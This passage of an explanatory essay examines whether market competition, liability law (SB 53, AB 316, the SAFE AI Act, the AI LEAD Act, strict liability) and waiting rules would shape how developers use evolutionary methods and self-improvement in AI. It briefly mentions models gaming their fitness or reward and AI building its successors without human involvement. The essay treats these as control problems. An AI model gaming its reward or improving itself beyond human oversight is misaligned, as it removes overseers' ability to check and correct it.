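Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, although Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reports. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

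The delay shows that at least one developer will give up some speed for more control, but not how much speed or whether others will do the same. Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

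Competition pushes developers towards whichever method produces a better system sooner for the same money. At present that usually means gradient descent for large networks and evolution for some pieces of code. If evolution became the quicker way to produce large networks, competition would push developers to adopt it, and a company that refused because its control would be weak could lose its position to one that didn't.

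### Would liability make developers more careful?

Developers might value control more if they had to pay for the harm their systems caused. The title of a commentary by the law firm Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers: An Uncertain Future*, suggests that existing US law is unsettled. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish security protocols and transparency reports but, unlike an earlier bill, SB 1047, doesn't make them liable for harm, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

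Another Californian bill, AB 316, applies more directly to evolved systems. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that the bill, which the legislature passed, prevents a developer from defending a civil case by arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. Under such a rule, a company could not escape a claim by saying that its program had evolved the harmful behaviour on its own. The claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

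*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a proposal in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Fitness gaming is unintended by definition, so such a law could cover harm from it, but it could also cover harm from a model that gamed its reward under gradient descent. The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

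The AI LEAD Act, another federal proposal, could matter more for the choice of method. A person suing over a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. If an evolved boiler controller overheated the water and a simple hand-written temperature limit would have prevented it, the claimant could point to the missing limit. The developer's easiest remedy would be to add the limit and keep the evolved controller, so this test would do more to encourage safeguards than to discourage evolution.

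The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has proposed strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The institute argues that this would give companies a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Its model bill would also let injured people sue directly and would cancel contracts that pass the cost to someone else.

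Strict liability would give a company a financial reason to avoid evolution if the extra expected liability exceeded the extra earnings. Suppose an evolved system would earn the company $10 million more than a gradient-trained one, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, compared with 0.5 per cent for the gradient-trained system. The extra risk adds $5 million to the company's expected liability, so evolution is still more profitable. If the evolved system's chance is 2 per cent, the extra liability is $15 million and evolution is less profitable.

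However, the company may not be able to pay $1 billion. If it has only $100 million to lose, the extra expected cost at 2 per cent falls to $1.5 million, and the incentive disappears. Liability also works only if the company can estimate how the risks of the two methods differ, and no reliable figures exist for advanced AI.

Liability may lead developers who have a choice to prefer source code they can inspect. An engineer can trace a bad decision by Google's scheduler to a formula and show what would have prevented it, which is much harder with a neural network. So a company worried about being sued could have more reason to evolve code, provided the code works as well as a neural network would.

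### Would developers evolve whole systems if it were cheap?

Nobody has evolved a complete advanced AI system, but cost is enough to explain why. By Cotra's estimate, rerunning evolution is far beyond any company's means, so no company has had to decide whether the result would be too hard to control. The absence of such systems is therefore little evidence of whether weak control would deter developers.

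Uses of evolution that need less computation give better evidence. Researchers began to fine-tune large language models with evolution strategies once small populations proved to be enough, and EGGROLL then made large populations practical. Google began to evolve practical code once language models could often produce useful edits. In these cases developers used evolution after it came to need less computation, without first solving the problem of control.

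They still kept a good deal of control by choosing the tests, keeping the searches separate from their working systems and examining the results before using them. One example from AI development itself is Google's work on matrix multiplication. Gemini language models wrote the changes that made Gemini's training faster, which Novikov and colleagues describe as Gemini optimising its own training. The search took days instead of months of engineering work. It evolved only the rule for dividing up the calculation, so a bad rule could slow the calculation but not change its answer. The team also tested the winning rule on matrix shapes that the search had not used.

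The problems of control and computing power also overlap, as the second reader of Regehr's post suspected. People can make up for not understanding a system by testing it more, and testing takes computing power. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes three million tests. Running that many on every candidate in a search of 1,773 rounds, the length of ASI-Evolve's attention search, would take more than five billion tests. Testing only the winner would take far fewer, but if it failed, people might have to repeat the search.

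Developers' statements about self-improvement give some idea of how they would treat a search over whole systems that took little compute. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker). He objects to removing people from the process, whichever method the model uses. A fully automated laboratory would therefore count as full self-improvement even if it used only gradient descent, while an evolutionary search that people supervised would not.

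Anthropic has adopted a first restriction of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

How much such a wait would slow an evolutionary search depends on what evolves. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds with the same underlying language models. If one of those models had been a new frontier model, Anthropic's rule would have delayed the start by 14 days and had no further effect. But if every round trained a new frontier model and used it to design the next model, 80 rounds would require about three years of waiting under Anthropic's rule, and 13 to 20 years under the proposed law.

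A faster process might need far fewer rounds. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines that Claude might reach a dangerous level in only six more generations. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which would give people much more time to study each model but might still not be enough to understand it.

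Amodei's statements are evidence that at least one leading developer would hesitate to let whole systems evolve without supervision, even if the computation were cheap. They are weaker evidence about what that developer would do if a rival went ahead. He is asking for legislation partly because he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to hold.

Governments may take that decision away from companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, a federal centre that tests AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. They write that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that recommendations from the state's governor would let California cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems.

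A cap of this kind would address a worry about control by limiting computation, and it would restrict evolving whole large models more than evolving parts of a system. Suppose a company could use only as much computation for automated research as Grok 4's training took. It could run about 600,000 tests as large as the final ones in ASI-Evolve's attention search, which is plenty for evolving parts of a system. But it could train only one candidate the size of Grok 4, and evolution needs more than one candidate to select from.
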